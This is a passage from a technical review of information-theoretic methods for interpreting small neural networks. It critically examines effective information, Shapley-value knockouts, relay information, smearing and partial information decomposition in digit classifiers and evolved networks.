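Marrow and colleagues counted states by sorting the activations into equal intervals, so the number of bits depends on how many intervals they chose, as in the dispute over compression. They reply that the information is infinite only with infinitely many intervals, and that the curves keep their shape from 8 intervals to 64, which supports comparisons made with a fixed number of intervals.

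They also split effective information into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum of what each connection would transmit if it were the only one. Degeneracy is the part of this sum that disappears because connections overlap:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

For example, suppose a binary neuron turns on if either of its two binary inputs is on. Each input alone would transmit 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. With both inputs random, the neuron is on in three cases out of four and transmits only 0.81 bits. The difference, 1.19 bits, is the degeneracy. It arises because an observer who sees the neuron turn on can't tell which input caused it.

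Marrow and colleagues trained two tiny networks, each from three random starts. One had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons and identified iris species from four measurements of the flower. The other had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 and classified the digits 0 to 4, shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. They used 10 million random patterns for each estimate. According to an appendix in the preprint, this was enough for the estimate to settle in layers of up to six neurons, with each neuron's activity divided into 8 intervals. Six such neurons have 262,144 possible states, while 20 would have about 10¹⁸.

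Effective information changed most when the error was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit. When Marrow and colleagues plotted sensitivity against degeneracy, the layers of the digit network moved further apart during training than those of the flower network. In many cases sensitivity rose first and degeneracy later. They suggest that harder tasks require layers to take on more distinct roles, which may help the network generalise. Two tasks with three runs each are weak evidence for this explanation, and the comparison between effective information and error is by eye.

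Marrow and colleagues also trained a digit network with five hidden layers, which was as accurate as the original. All five layers barely moved in the plot, and the team concluded that redundant layers contribute nothing to the network's causal structure. But the network had learned the task, so a layer that barely moves in the plot may still be necessary. Removing one layer from the trained network would have tested this directly.

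Random activity also includes many patterns that no real digit would produce. Effective information therefore measures what the connections can transmit, but it can't show which of them the network uses to recognize a 4.

### Why one knockout at a time can mislead

Knocking out a neuron tests its role while the network performs its task. But Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that even a complete set of single knockouts can give confusing results. Their network played the arcade game Space Invaders. It had 12 inputs describing two successive frames of the screen, six outputs for the possible actions, one hidden neuron, and 51 connections. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen both the connections and their weights. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

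Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Disabling a connection from one output neuron to itself did the most damage, but disabling that neuron along with all 11 of its connections did almost none.

The neuron stood for "no action". One input strongly excited it, and its connection to itself suppressed it again. Cutting only the self-connection left the neuron overactive, and the network kept selecting "no action". Cutting the exciting input as well restored normal play, and cutting that input alone did no harm. Similarly, in cats, a second brain lesion can reverse a deficit caused by the first.

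To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the members of a group. One starts with every element disabled and restores them one by one in some order. Each element gets credit for the change in score when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

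Here n is the number of elements, S is the set of elements restored before element i in a given order, v(S) is the network's score with only the elements in S working, and the sum is over all n! orders.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the network scores 300 when both the loop and the exciting input work, 100 when only the loop is cut, and 300 when only the input is cut or both are. If we start with both cut and restore the loop and then the input, neither step changes the score. If we restore the input first, the score falls by 200, and restoring the loop then raises it by 200. Averaged over the two orders, the credit is +100 for the loop and −100 for the input. The table compares this pair with two others. For the symmetry detector, the score is the number of patterns classified correctly out of 64.

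| Pair of elements | Both work | First cut | Second cut | Both cut | Loss from each single cut | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the symmetry detector | 64 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 28 and 28 | 28 and 28 |
| Two copies of the same neuron | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Loop and exciting input | 300 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 200 and 0 | 100 and −100 |

In the symmetry detector, the two methods agree because each hidden unit handles its own 28 patterns. When two neurons are copies of each other, only the Shapley value assigns either one any credit. Brains can also contain such backups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere and its activity recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover before the task's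 delay ended.

The full calculation quickly becomes impractical, because 51 connections have about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of knockouts. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. The "no action" neuron now ranked as the most important neuron, and its loop as the most important connection. The exciting input, which had seemed unimportant in single knockouts, had a large negative value.

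A negative Shapley value means that an element lowers the score on average across many damaged networks, so removing it from the intact network may not help. In the worked example, the exciting input has a value of −100 because it does harm in the damaged networks that lack the suppressing loop, but cutting it in the intact network doesn't improve the score. Single knockouts are the better test for deciding which one connection to remove from a working network. The Shapley value is more useful for finding elements whose role depends on others, though it doesn't reveal what that role is. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the suppressing loop by examining the neurons' activity afterwards.

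Another of their results shows that agreement between two measurements can be misleading. The single knockouts that lowered the score most also tended to disturb the correlations between neurons most, so the two measurements seemed to support the same ranking. But the Shapley values had no such relationship with the disturbance.

The study examined one network, which played rather badly and was wastefully built, since evolution had added a loop to cancel a harmful input instead of removing the input. It shows that single knockouts can mislead in a very small network, but not how often they do. Fakhar and Hilgetag leave open how common such wasteful arrangements are in larger networks.

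Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to digit classifiers in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, calculating Shapley values for 200 hidden neurons in networks trained on MNIST with and without a penalty on large weights. In networks trained with the penalty, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 still left about 50% accuracy, so accuracy depended on more of the neurons. In networks trained without a penalty and with no more than about 50 hidden neurons, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its contribution. They also used the method on a language model with 56 billion parameters.

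## Finding which hidden neurons carry the answer, 2021–2023

Knockouts and Shapley values show how much a neuron matters to a network's score, but not what information it carries. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at Michigan State University and Dalarna University in Sweden developed methods for finding the groups of neurons that carry a particular piece of information, such as whether an image shows a 3. Their main test used a digit classifier they had assembled from parts with known roles.

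### Information split between neurons

Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, measured how many neurons one has to read together to recover a piece of information. They call this number its fragmentation. For a variable Y, it is the size of the smallest group of neurons S for which

I(S;Y) ≥ θ H(Y)

where θ is the fraction of Y's entropy that the group has to account for. With θ = 1, the group must predict Y perfectly. A fragmentation of 1 means that a single neuron is enough.

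They tested this on networks produced by simulated evolution. A program started with 100 random networks, favoured those that scored best, copied them with random mutations, and repeated this for thousands of generations. Most of the networks were Markov Brains, in which logic gates replace weighted sums and every node is 0 or 1. Each had eight memory nodes, so there were only 255 groups of nodes to check.

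In one task, the network received a stream of random bits and had to repeat, on five outputs, the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. After 40,000 generations, 100 of the 250 runs had produced a perfect network. In the simplest of these, a single memory node predicted each output. In another, the output for the longest delay depended on two memory nodes, neither of which gave any information about it alone. One node held the required bit xₜ combined with the next bit by exclusive-or, and the other held the next bit. Combining the two nodes cancelled the extra bit:

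(xₜ ⊕ xₜ₊₁) ⊕ xₜ₊₁ = xₜ

This is the same arrangement as Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover's M ⊕ Z example, but here it evolved rather than being designed. Bohm and colleagues call it encryption because the extra bit works like the key to a cipher. In a third perfect network, one output depended on three memory nodes. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how a network stores its information.

In a harder task, the information may not have been in the neurons. The network controlled a paddle that had to catch or avoid falling blocks, depending on their size and direction. Even late in a block's fall, when the networks had usually settled on a movement, the memory nodes of three networks that performed the task perfectly did not hold complete information about many of the block's properties. Bohm and colleagues suggest that a network may lose this information once it has settled on a movement,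 or that the paddle's position may serve as a memory, because it determines what the sensors detect next.

Networks that stored information in more complicated ways were also more vulnerable to mutation. Among networks that performed the block task perfectly, random mutations lowered the score more when tracing the flow of information took more connections. This held for Markov Brains and for recurrent networks with ordinary weighted sums. The recurrent networks all had the same number of weights, so their result can't be explained by some networks having more parts to damage.

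A group of neurons can also predict a variable without influencing it, for example by mirroring the neurons that do. Bohm and colleagues ruled out some of these groups by checking whether a connection existed. That check does not help with an ordinary digit classifier, because every hidden neuron connects to every output.

### A classifier assembled from ten small ones

Hintze and Adami addressed this problem with a measure that includes the network's answer as well as the hidden neurons and the correct digit. To test it, they compared two 784-20-10 digit classifiers. They trained the first, the full network, on all ten digits in the usual way.

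Hintze and Adami assembled the second network, the composite network, from ten separately trained networks, each with 784 inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each small network learned to tell one digit from the other nine. They trained these to 98% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network that always outputs "no" on MNIST. They then placed the ten networks side by side without further training. Each output receives values only from its own two hidden neurons, so 180 of the 200 weights between the hidden layer and the output are zero.

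The composite network is a positive control, a test whose correct result is known in advance. Information can reach the output for the digit 3 only through the two neurons trained on that digit, so a method for finding the neurons that carry the answer "3" should pick out that pair. If the method failed here, there would be no reason to trust it on the full network, where nobody knows the correct result.

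The control is imperfect. A neuron trained to detect 1s may also respond to some 7s, because the digits look alike, and so carry some information about 7s. Also, the network answers with the digit that has the largest output, so whether it answers "3" depends partly on the other nine pairs.

### Relay information

Hintze and Adami divide the hidden neurons into two groups. Y_R is the group under test, and Y₀ contains all the other hidden neurons. The relay information of Y_R is

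I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

X_in is the correct digit, not the image, so its entropy is at most 3.32 bits. X_out is the network's answer. The expression stands for the information that the correct digit, the answer and the group Y_R all share, once the state of the other neurons is known. It can be written as a difference between two ordinary quantities:

I_R = I(X_in; X_out | Y₀) − I(X_in; X_out | Y₀, Y_R)

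The first term is how much the answer reveals about the digit to an observer who already knows the state of the other neurons. The second is how much the answer still reveals when the observer also knows the state of Y_R. The exact state of the whole hidden layer determines the answer, so for exact states the second term is zero and relay information equals the first term.

In the symmetry detector, an observer who knows the state of hidden unit B is still missing 0.43 bits about the answer, so the relay information of unit A is 0.43 bits. Knocking out A reduced the information that the network transmits from 0.54 bits to 0.11, also a loss of 0.43 bits. The two quantities match exactly because the damaged network transmits all the information that B holds. They can differ in a larger network, where the outputs may not be able to use all the information in the surviving neurons.

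For a single digit, Hintze and Adami replace X_in with whether the image shows that digit, and X_out with whether the network gives that answer. If a tenth of the images show a 3, the new X_in has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so no group can relay more than that about 3s.

To count states, they reduce each hidden neuron's value to 0 or 1. They use k-means clustering, which sorts the values into two groups so that each value is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. Their earlier work used the median as the boundary, which forces half the images into each group. If a neuron's value is near 1 for every image of a 3 and near −1 for every other digit, clustering separates the 3s from the rest and keeps all 0.47 bits of information about the digit. The median groups the 3s with four-ninths of the other images, which leaves only 0.11 bits.

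### Removing neurons one at a time

Besides testing every possible group, Hintze and Adami used a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without looking further ahead:

1. Start with all 20 neurons in Y_R and none in Y₀.
2. Try moving each neuron to Y₀ on its own, and calculate the relay information of the neurons left in Y_R.
3. Make permanent the move that leaves the most relay information.
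4. Repeat with the remaining neurons until none is left.

The first round takes 20 calculations, the second 19, and so on, for a total of 210, compared with 1,048,575 for the full search. The shorter search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits instead of 24 hours. The paper's prose describes the algorithm correctly, but its printed pseudocode has "min" in the third step, which would discard the most important neuron first.

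A network with three hidden neurons shows how the algorithm works and how it can fail. Suppose there are four equally likely digits, so identifying one takes 2 bits, and the network always answers correctly. Neuron A distinguishes the first two digits from the last two, and neuron B distinguishes the two digits within each pair. Neuron C responds only to pen thickness in one version of the network and is an exact copy of A in the other. The table gives the relay information of every group of neurons.

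| Neurons in Y_R | C responds to pen thickness | C is a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A, B | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| A, C | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B, C | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When C responds to pen thickness, removing it loses no information, while removing A or B loses 1 bit. The algorithm removes C first and correctly keeps A and B.

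When C is a copy of A, all three pairs relay 1 bit, so the three possible first removals are tied. If the algorithm happens to remove B, the only neuron that could not be replaced, it is left with A and C, and after the next removal the remaining neuron has zero relay information. The full search would have found that B alone relays 1 bit. Hintze and Adami mention following every tied option separately as a possible remedy, but they did not pursue it because it takes longer and they did not expect redundant groups to be common.

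They also prove that, without redundancy, greedy removal is never deceptive, meaning that removing two neurons together never does less damage than removing the one that seemed least important. Removing neurons 1 and 2 does at least as much damage as removing neuron 1 alone, so if removing neuron 3 alone did the least damage, removing the pair must do more.

But the proof is about a simpler quantity, I(X_out; Y_R), which ignores the state of the other neurons. By this measure, if C is a copy of A, then A and B together still carry 2 bits, and so do B and C, so the algorithm would safely remove one of the copies first. The proof also does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best group of every size. Suppose two neurons carry 1 bit only as an encrypted pair, and a third carries half a bit by itself. Using the simpler measure, the algorithm removes the third neuron first. When it then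 removes one of the pair, the remaining neuron carries no information by itself, so keeping the third neuron would have been better.

The evidence for the algorithm is therefore mainly empirical. Hintze and Adami compared its choices with the full search for each digit in both networks, and fewer than 0.9% of groups had more relay information than the greedy choice. This puts the greedy choice near the top but allows for many better groups, since 0.9% of the 184,756 ways to choose ten neurons out of 20 is about 1,660. Hintze and Adami attribute the algorithm's failures to find the best group to redundancy and to errors in estimating entropy from a limited number of images.

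### What the search found

To rank the neurons, Hintze and Adami defined a neuron's importance as the sum of the relay information lost at every removal up to and including its own, so the neuron removed last always gets the full total. Using only the loss at a neuron's own removal would be misleading for an encrypted pair, because all the loss would occur when the first member was removed, and the second would seem to contribute nothing.

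This solves the problem of encrypted pairs but makes the scores depend on order. In the three-neuron network where C responds to pen thickness, A and B have equivalent roles, but whichever goes first gets an importance of 1 bit and the other gets 2. The scores are therefore better for separating neurons that matter from those that don't than for comparing the ones that matter.

In the composite network, the method correctly identified the two neurons trained on each digit as important for that digit, apart from some sampling noise. These neurons also stood out on a second measure, essentiality, which is the relay information lost when a single neuron is removed from the full set. One neuron scored as important for the digit 1 but was not essential for it, which Hintze and Adami interpret as redundancy.

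The full network had no such structure. Neurons that were important for one digit were often important for several others, so the groups for different digits overlapped heavily. Many important neurons were not essential, and Hintze and Adami conclude from this that the network stores much of its information redundantly.

That conclusion depends on which version of the measure one uses. With the simpler quantity from the proof, a neuron that has a copy is not essential, as intended. But such a neuron can count as essential under the formula for relay information as written. In the table, moving A out of the full set reduces the relay information from 2 bits to 1 even though A's copy remains. The same formula would give a member of an encrypted pair an essentiality of zero, even though the network can't do without it. The finding that the groups overlap is more reliable because it does not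 depend on essentiality.

### Checking the groups with knockouts

A group of neurons may carry information that the network doesn't use, so Hintze and Adami also knocked out groups and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each digit. Larger groups tend to relay more information, and removing them tends to do more damage. Hintze and Adami therefore used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much group size and relay information each contributed to the damage.

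They report that relay information predicted damage much better than group size did, explaining at least 75% of the variation for every digit in the composite network and at least 45% in the full network. They suggest that the relationship is weaker in the full network because the information is spread over more neurons.

These results are stronger than those of Venkatesh and colleagues, whose flow measure explained less than 4% of the effect of cutting single connections in an MNIST network. Much of the difference may come from the size of the intervention, since Hintze and Adami knocked out whole groups of neurons.

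The regression included group size, so the percentages of variation it explains may not be due to relay information alone. It also assumed that damage grows in proportion to both relay information and group size. If damage instead grows slowly at first and then steeply as the last few neurons disappear, the regression could attribute an effect of group size to relay information. The groups overlap because they are all drawn from the same 20 neurons, so a million of them provide much less evidence than a million separate experiments. The published results describe one full network and one composite network, although Hintze and Adami report that training others made only a marginal difference.

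### A million patterns and 60,000 images

Twenty two-level neurons have over a million possible patterns, far too many to count reliably with 60,000 training images. Hintze and Adami discuss the problem in an appendix, using an older formula for the error in an entropy estimated by counting:

ΔH = (M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here M is the number of patterns and N is the number of images. If all the patterns occur, the error is 12.6 bits, much larger than the 3.32 bits the network has to transmit.

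They reply that a trained network uses very few of its possible patterns. They measured the entropy of the hidden layer as 3.319 bits, which corresponds to an effective number of 2^3.319 = 9.98 patterns. With ten patterns, the error is only about 0.0001 bits. As further evidence, they clustered the hidden layer's original, graded values and found that the best number of clusters was about ten. When they plotted these values, images of the same digit lay close together.

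The general point is sound, because training does make images of the same digit produce similar activity. But the calculation is flawed, because the formula needs the number of patterns that can occur, including rare ones, and the entropy does not give that number. Ten clear clusters can also contain a very large number of patterns. Suppose that each digit has a typical pattern, and each neuron departs from it independently in 5% of images. The ten clusters would be easy to see, but only 36% of the images would match their digit's typical pattern exactly. The hidden layer's entropy would be about 9 bits, yet any of the million patterns could occur.

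The figure of 3.319 bits is surprising. It would require nearly every image of a given digit to produce the same pattern in all 20 neurons, which seems unlikely in a network that still misreads 4% of the images. The figure is also almost exactly the entropy of the ten digit labels, so it may describe the labels instead of the hidden layer.

The shortage of images affects some groups much more than others. Calculating a single neuron's relay information requires the state of the other 19. If every image in the sample produced a different pattern in those 19 neurons, the pattern would identify the image and therefore its digit. The network's answer would then add no information about the digit, and the neuron's estimated relay information would be zero whatever the neuron did. The estimates for small groups, which matter most in the search for a minimal group, are therefore the most likely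 to be too low.

The two-level coding also leaves part of the information that the network transmits out of the measurement. The output neurons receive the graded values, so two images with the same pattern of zeros and ones can get different answers. One could test how much this matters by replacing each hidden value with the average of its cluster and running the rest of the network unchanged. If accuracy stayed near 96%, the coding would have kept most of what the outputs use. Hintze and Adami do not report such a test.

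The recovery of the known pairs and the knockout results support the method better than the appendix does, because neither how the composite network was built nor the damage from a knockout depends on counting patterns. These results suggest that relay information is useful for ranking groups in a network of this size, even if its values in bits are unreliable.

Larger networks would make the shortage of images worse. Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy algorithm could analyse 1,000 hidden neurons in the 24 hours that the full search needs for 20. This is reasonable, because 50 times as many neurons require about 2,500 times as many calculations, which would increase the algorithm's time from 30 seconds to 21 hours. But with 1,000 neurons, nearly every image would have its own pattern, and the measured relay information of small groups would be close to zero for lack of data.

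### Does back-propagation spread information?

Hintze and Adami regard the full network's overlapping groups as further evidence that back-propagation spreads each function over all the neurons, an effect they call smearing. The term comes from *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018), which measures how much information each neuron holds about several features, such as a falling block's size, location and direction. To calculate a neuron's smearing, the paper takes the smaller of the two amounts for each pair of features and adds these up. A neuron with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size has a smearing of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits. A neuron that holds information about only one feature has a smearing of zero.

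Hintze and colleagues found the least smearing in Markov Brains, more in LSTMs and the most in simple recurrent networks. The less smeared types were also more robust when random values replaced some of the sensor readings. All of these networks were evolved, and none were trained with back-propagation, so the differences can't be due to the training method. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from the wiring, because Markov Brains have few connections while the other two types connect nearly everything to everything.

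*Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) directly compared two training methods, using recurrent networks with 16 neurons in the recurrent layer. The networks had to sort blocks into eight kinds by size, brightness and position. Evolution produced 50 networks and back-propagation another 50, and all 100 performed perfectly. In the evolved networks, information passed between significantly smaller groups of neurons, and random changes to the weights did less harm.

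This fits how the two methods work. Back-propagation adjusts all the weights at each step, whereas a mutation changes only a few, and evolution keeps the changes that help. The comparison is good evidence that the training method affects how widely a network spreads its information, at least in small recurrent networks, but not that back-propagation always spreads information over the whole layer. In the digit classifiers that Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues trained with a penalty on large weights, removing 160 of the 200 hidden neurons made no difference to accuracy.

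Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, used relay information to measure smearing in many more digit classifiers. They trained 100 784-20-10 networks at each of several dropout rates, all to at least 96% accuracy. For every network, they calculated each neuron's importance for each digit and applied the 2018 formula, with the ten digits in place of the block's features.

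Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates, as one might expect, since a network whose neurons randomly switch off during training can't rely on any one of them. Sardar and colleagues also measured how easily the networks could be fooled by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the error. Less smeared networks kept more of their accuracy, and the correlation was highly significant. Dropout made networks slightly harder to fool at rates around 5%, but easier at higher rates.

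They conclude that reducing smearing could make networks harder to fool. But the correlation combines networks trained at all the dropout rates, and high rates both increased smearing and made networks easier to fool. Dropout could therefore produce the correlation even if smearing had no effect. Comparing networks trained at the same dropout rate would remove this explanation.

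## How information is shared among neurons, 2022–2026

In Hintze and Adami's ordinary digit classifier, the groups of neurons that carried information about different digits overlapped heavily. Neurons in such a group may hold copies of the same information or fragments that are informative only in combination. Between 2022 and 2026, several researchers, many of them in Göttingen, Germany, tried to measure how much of each kind of information a layer contains.

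### Four unknowns and three equations

Two neurons, A and B, can hold information about the correct answer Y in four ways. It can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B, or synergistic. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, gives each part a size in bits so that the parts add up to the mutual information:

I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B;Y) = redundant + unique to B

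I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Mutual information supplies the three left-hand sides, but there are four unknowns. If each neuron carries 1 bit and the two together carry 2, they could hold one unique bit each, or one redundant bit and one synergistic bit between them. Solving the equations requires a definition of one of the parts, usually the redundancy, and the other three then follow by subtraction.

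Adding more neurons produces mixed parts. With a third neuron C, for example, one part is the information that an observer can get only from C alone or from A and B together. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, count 7,579 parts for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. Mutual information supplies only 31 equations for five neurons and 63 for six. The full method is therefore limited to about five neurons. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of redundancy, but even an agreed definition would not remove this limit.

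### The dispute over redundancy

Williams and Beer's own definition of redundancy gives an odd result when two neurons each show the result of one of two independent coin flips and the answer Y is the pair of results. Each neuron always provides 1 bit about Y, and the definition counts the smaller of the two amounts, so the redundancy is 1 bit, even though neither coin gives any information about the other. Critics objected that the neurons provide equal amounts of different information.

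One remedy is to require zero redundancy in this case. Another, the shared-exclusions measure, starts from what observers of different neurons know in common. Suppose both coins show 0. One observer sees that A is 0 and the other sees that B is 0, so both know that at least one coin shows 0. That rules out one of the four pairs, (1, 1), and raises the probability of the true pair from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is log₂ of the ratio of these probabilities, log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.

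| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each neuron | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 bits | 0.585 bits | 0.415 bits |
| Zero redundancy for independent coins | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. A new definition is unlikely to settle the matter, because some of the properties people want contradict each other. Ordinary mutual information is never negative, does not depend on how one labels or orders the values, and obeys a chain rule. Under the chain rule, the information about a two-part answer is the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency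 Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that a decomposition cannot have all three properties.

The proof again uses two coins, A and B, and a bit D that records whether they differ. The answer is the pair A and D, and the redundancy depends on which is considered first. If A comes first, the redundancy is 0 bits, because neuron B gives no information about A and, once A is known, neuron A adds nothing about D. If D comes first, the neurons share no information about D, because neither gives any alone. But once D is known, each neuron is enough to work out A, so the redundancy is 1 bit.

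Requiring zero redundancy for independent coins leads to a further conflict with three neurons. Suppose they show A, B and D, and the answer is all three values. Each neuron carries 1 bit, but the total is only 2 bits because any two values determine the third, so some of the information must be redundant. Yet every pair of neurons is independent, so the requirement rules out redundancy between them. A definition that keeps the requirement must either allow negative amounts of information or depend on how one labels the answers.

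The shared-exclusions measure gives negative amounts even with two neurons. Suppose the answer is D alone and both coins show 0. Knowing that at least one coin is 0 leaves three possible pairs, and the coins match in only one of them. The probability of the true answer drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues think this is defensible, since shared knowledge can mislead, but that whoever proposes such a measure must justify it.

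Some researchers would rather drop the requirement that the parts of the information add up to the whole. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes two systems whose parts all match, under the axioms it adopts, but whose total information differs, so no formula could recover the total from the parts. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes a different rule for adding the parts in a three-variable system. Matthias and colleagues object that the names of the parts then lose their meaning. Any information in neuron A is either also in B or not, so A's redundant and unique parts ought to add up to everything A carries. This objection seems right to the extent that the purpose is to identify which neurons carry the information.

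### How many neurons one has to read

Ehrlich and colleagues chose the shared-exclusions measure and used it to study digit classifiers. For each part of the decomposition, they took m, the smallest number of neurons from which one can read that part. Redundant and unique information have m = 1, and information that requires two neurons together has m = 2. The average of m, weighted by the size of each part, is the representational complexity:

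C = Σ m × (bits in the part) / (total bits)

C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information, and it equals the number of neurons in the layer if none of it can be read without the whole layer. Ehrlich and colleagues calculated C for several small codes.

| Code | Representational complexity |
|---|---|
| 4 labels, with one neuron for each | 1 |
| 4 labels as two binary digits, with two neurons for each digit | 1.21 |
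| 16 labels as four binary digits, with one neuron for each digit | 1.67 |
| Whether exactly one of two eight-level neurons is high | 1.89 |
| Whether an odd or even number of three eight-level neurons is high | 2.83 |

These values depend on the definition of redundancy. For the two coins, C is 1.21 with shared exclusions, 1.5 with Williams and Beer's definition, and 1 with a definition that gives independent coins no redundancy. Negative redundancy also lowers C. A single neuron carries no information about an exclusive-or, so a pair would be expected to have a C of 2, but the measure gives 1.42 for two binary neurons and 1.89, the value in the table, for two neurons with eight levels each. A trend in C is therefore easier to interpret than its exact value.

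The digit networks were quantised, with eight possible values per neuron. They had three hidden layers of five neurons each, the largest width the full decomposition can handle. Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 networks for 100,000 epochs, to about 95% accuracy on the test images. C fell during training in all three layers, and it was lower in each layer than in the one before. It appeared to approach 1. When C is close to 1, nearly every piece of information about the digit is available from some single neuron, although identifying the digit may still take several neurons, each with a different piece.

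The output layer has one neuron per digit, a code with a C of 1, so the hidden layers might only have been adapting to that format. To check, Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose four outputs encode the digit in binary, a code with a C of 1.46. C in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten epochs and then fell below 1.46. C also fell in two five-neuron layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The decrease in C from layer to layer is less certain. In the same digit networks, an alternative measure that uses only ordinary entropies fell only in the first epochs and did not fall from layer to layer.

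A fall in C also does not show that a network generalises. In one experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues gave the images random labels, so the network could only memorise them. On the training images, C peaked at around epoch 200 and then fell, while accuracy on the test images stayed at chance.

For wider layers, they merged neurons into groups and treated each group as one large neuron. If every group has d neurons, the true C lies between the value for the groups and d times that value. Grouping ten neurons in pairs therefore determines C to within a factor of two. Splitting a hundred neurons into five groups would determine it only to within a factor of 20, which is too imprecise to be useful. Picking five neurons at random and ignoring the rest is worse, because information that seems to require two of the five may be available from a single neuron outside the sample.

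### Averages that need no definition of redundancy

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, in *Shannon observables*, avoided both the dispute and the millions of parts by asking for less. They compare this to physics, where one can measure the average energy of a gas without following every molecule. Their first average is the number of neurons that can each provide a typical piece of information without help:

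average redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

Here Xᵢ is a single neuron, X is the whole layer, and the sum is over all neurons. If three neurons can each provide a certain piece of information, the sum counts it three times, once in each neuron's term. Dividing by the total turns this count into an average, and the calculation doesn't use the sizes of the individual parts.

Their second average is the number of neurons that a typical piece of information cannot do without:

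average vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) / I(X;Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the neurons except Xᵢ, so each term is the information lost when that neuron is removed. Information that requires two particular neurons is lost when either is removed, so the sum counts it twice. For five neurons, computing the two averages requires 11 information quantities instead of 7,579 parts, and the number of quantities grows only linearly with the width of the layer.

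| System | Average redundancy | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: three neurons each hold the answer | 3 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: the answer combines all three neurons | 0 | 3 |
| Unique: one of three neurons holds the answer and the others are irrelevant | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of three neurons give the answer, but no single one does | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetry detector of 1986, two hidden units | 0.42 | 1.58 |

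The symmetry detector's bit counts give values of (0.114 + 0.114)/0.544 = 0.42 and (0.430 + 0.430)/0.544 = 1.58. If no part of the information is negative, an average redundancy of 0.42 means that at least 58% of the information is synergistic, whichever definition is used.

With two neurons, average redundancy and average vulnerability always add up to 2, so either can be calculated from the other. With three or more neurons they can vary separately, as the fourth row of the table shows. Gutknecht and colleagues give another example, an error-correcting code that sends four message bits along with three check bits. Without noise, one message bit has an average redundancy of 1, because it can be read directly from only one received bit. Its vulnerability is 0, because the other received bits are enough to restore it. Noise changes both values, and over some range of noise levels they rise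 together.

The first average, the average redundancy, is a rescaled version of the redundancy–synergy index, which is the sum of the single-neuron terms minus the total information. Neuroscientists had long used this index without agreeing on what it means for more than two neurons. It equals (average redundancy − 1) × total information. A piece of information that five neurons can each provide therefore counts four times in the index, while synergy counts once, however many neurons it requires.

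The method loses detail. Suppose the answer has two bits, one stored as the exclusive-or of two neurons and the other copied in each of two more neurons. Both averages are then 1, as in the unique example, even though no information is unique to one neuron. Measuring the two pairs separately would reveal the difference, but a researcher would already have to suspect that the neurons should be grouped this way.

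### Vulnerability and knockouts in a digit classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues calculated the averages for ten digit classifiers with the same three five-neuron layers and eight values per neuron. The classifiers' mean test accuracy was 95.5%. Average redundancy rose sharply in the first epoch. By the end of training, it was lower in the first layer than in either deeper layer in every run, but the order of the two deeper layers varied. Average vulnerability fell in every layer and every run. The main trends were the same with six and with ten values per neuron.

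This refines the earlier finding. C is 1 for both the copy and the unique example, so a fall towards 1 does not show whether each piece of information ends up in one neuron or in several. Rising redundancy and falling vulnerability suggest several. These results do not independently confirm the earlier finding, however, because Gutknecht and colleagues reused classifiers from the study by Ehrlich and colleagues, so both studies measured the same kind of network and, in part, the same networks.

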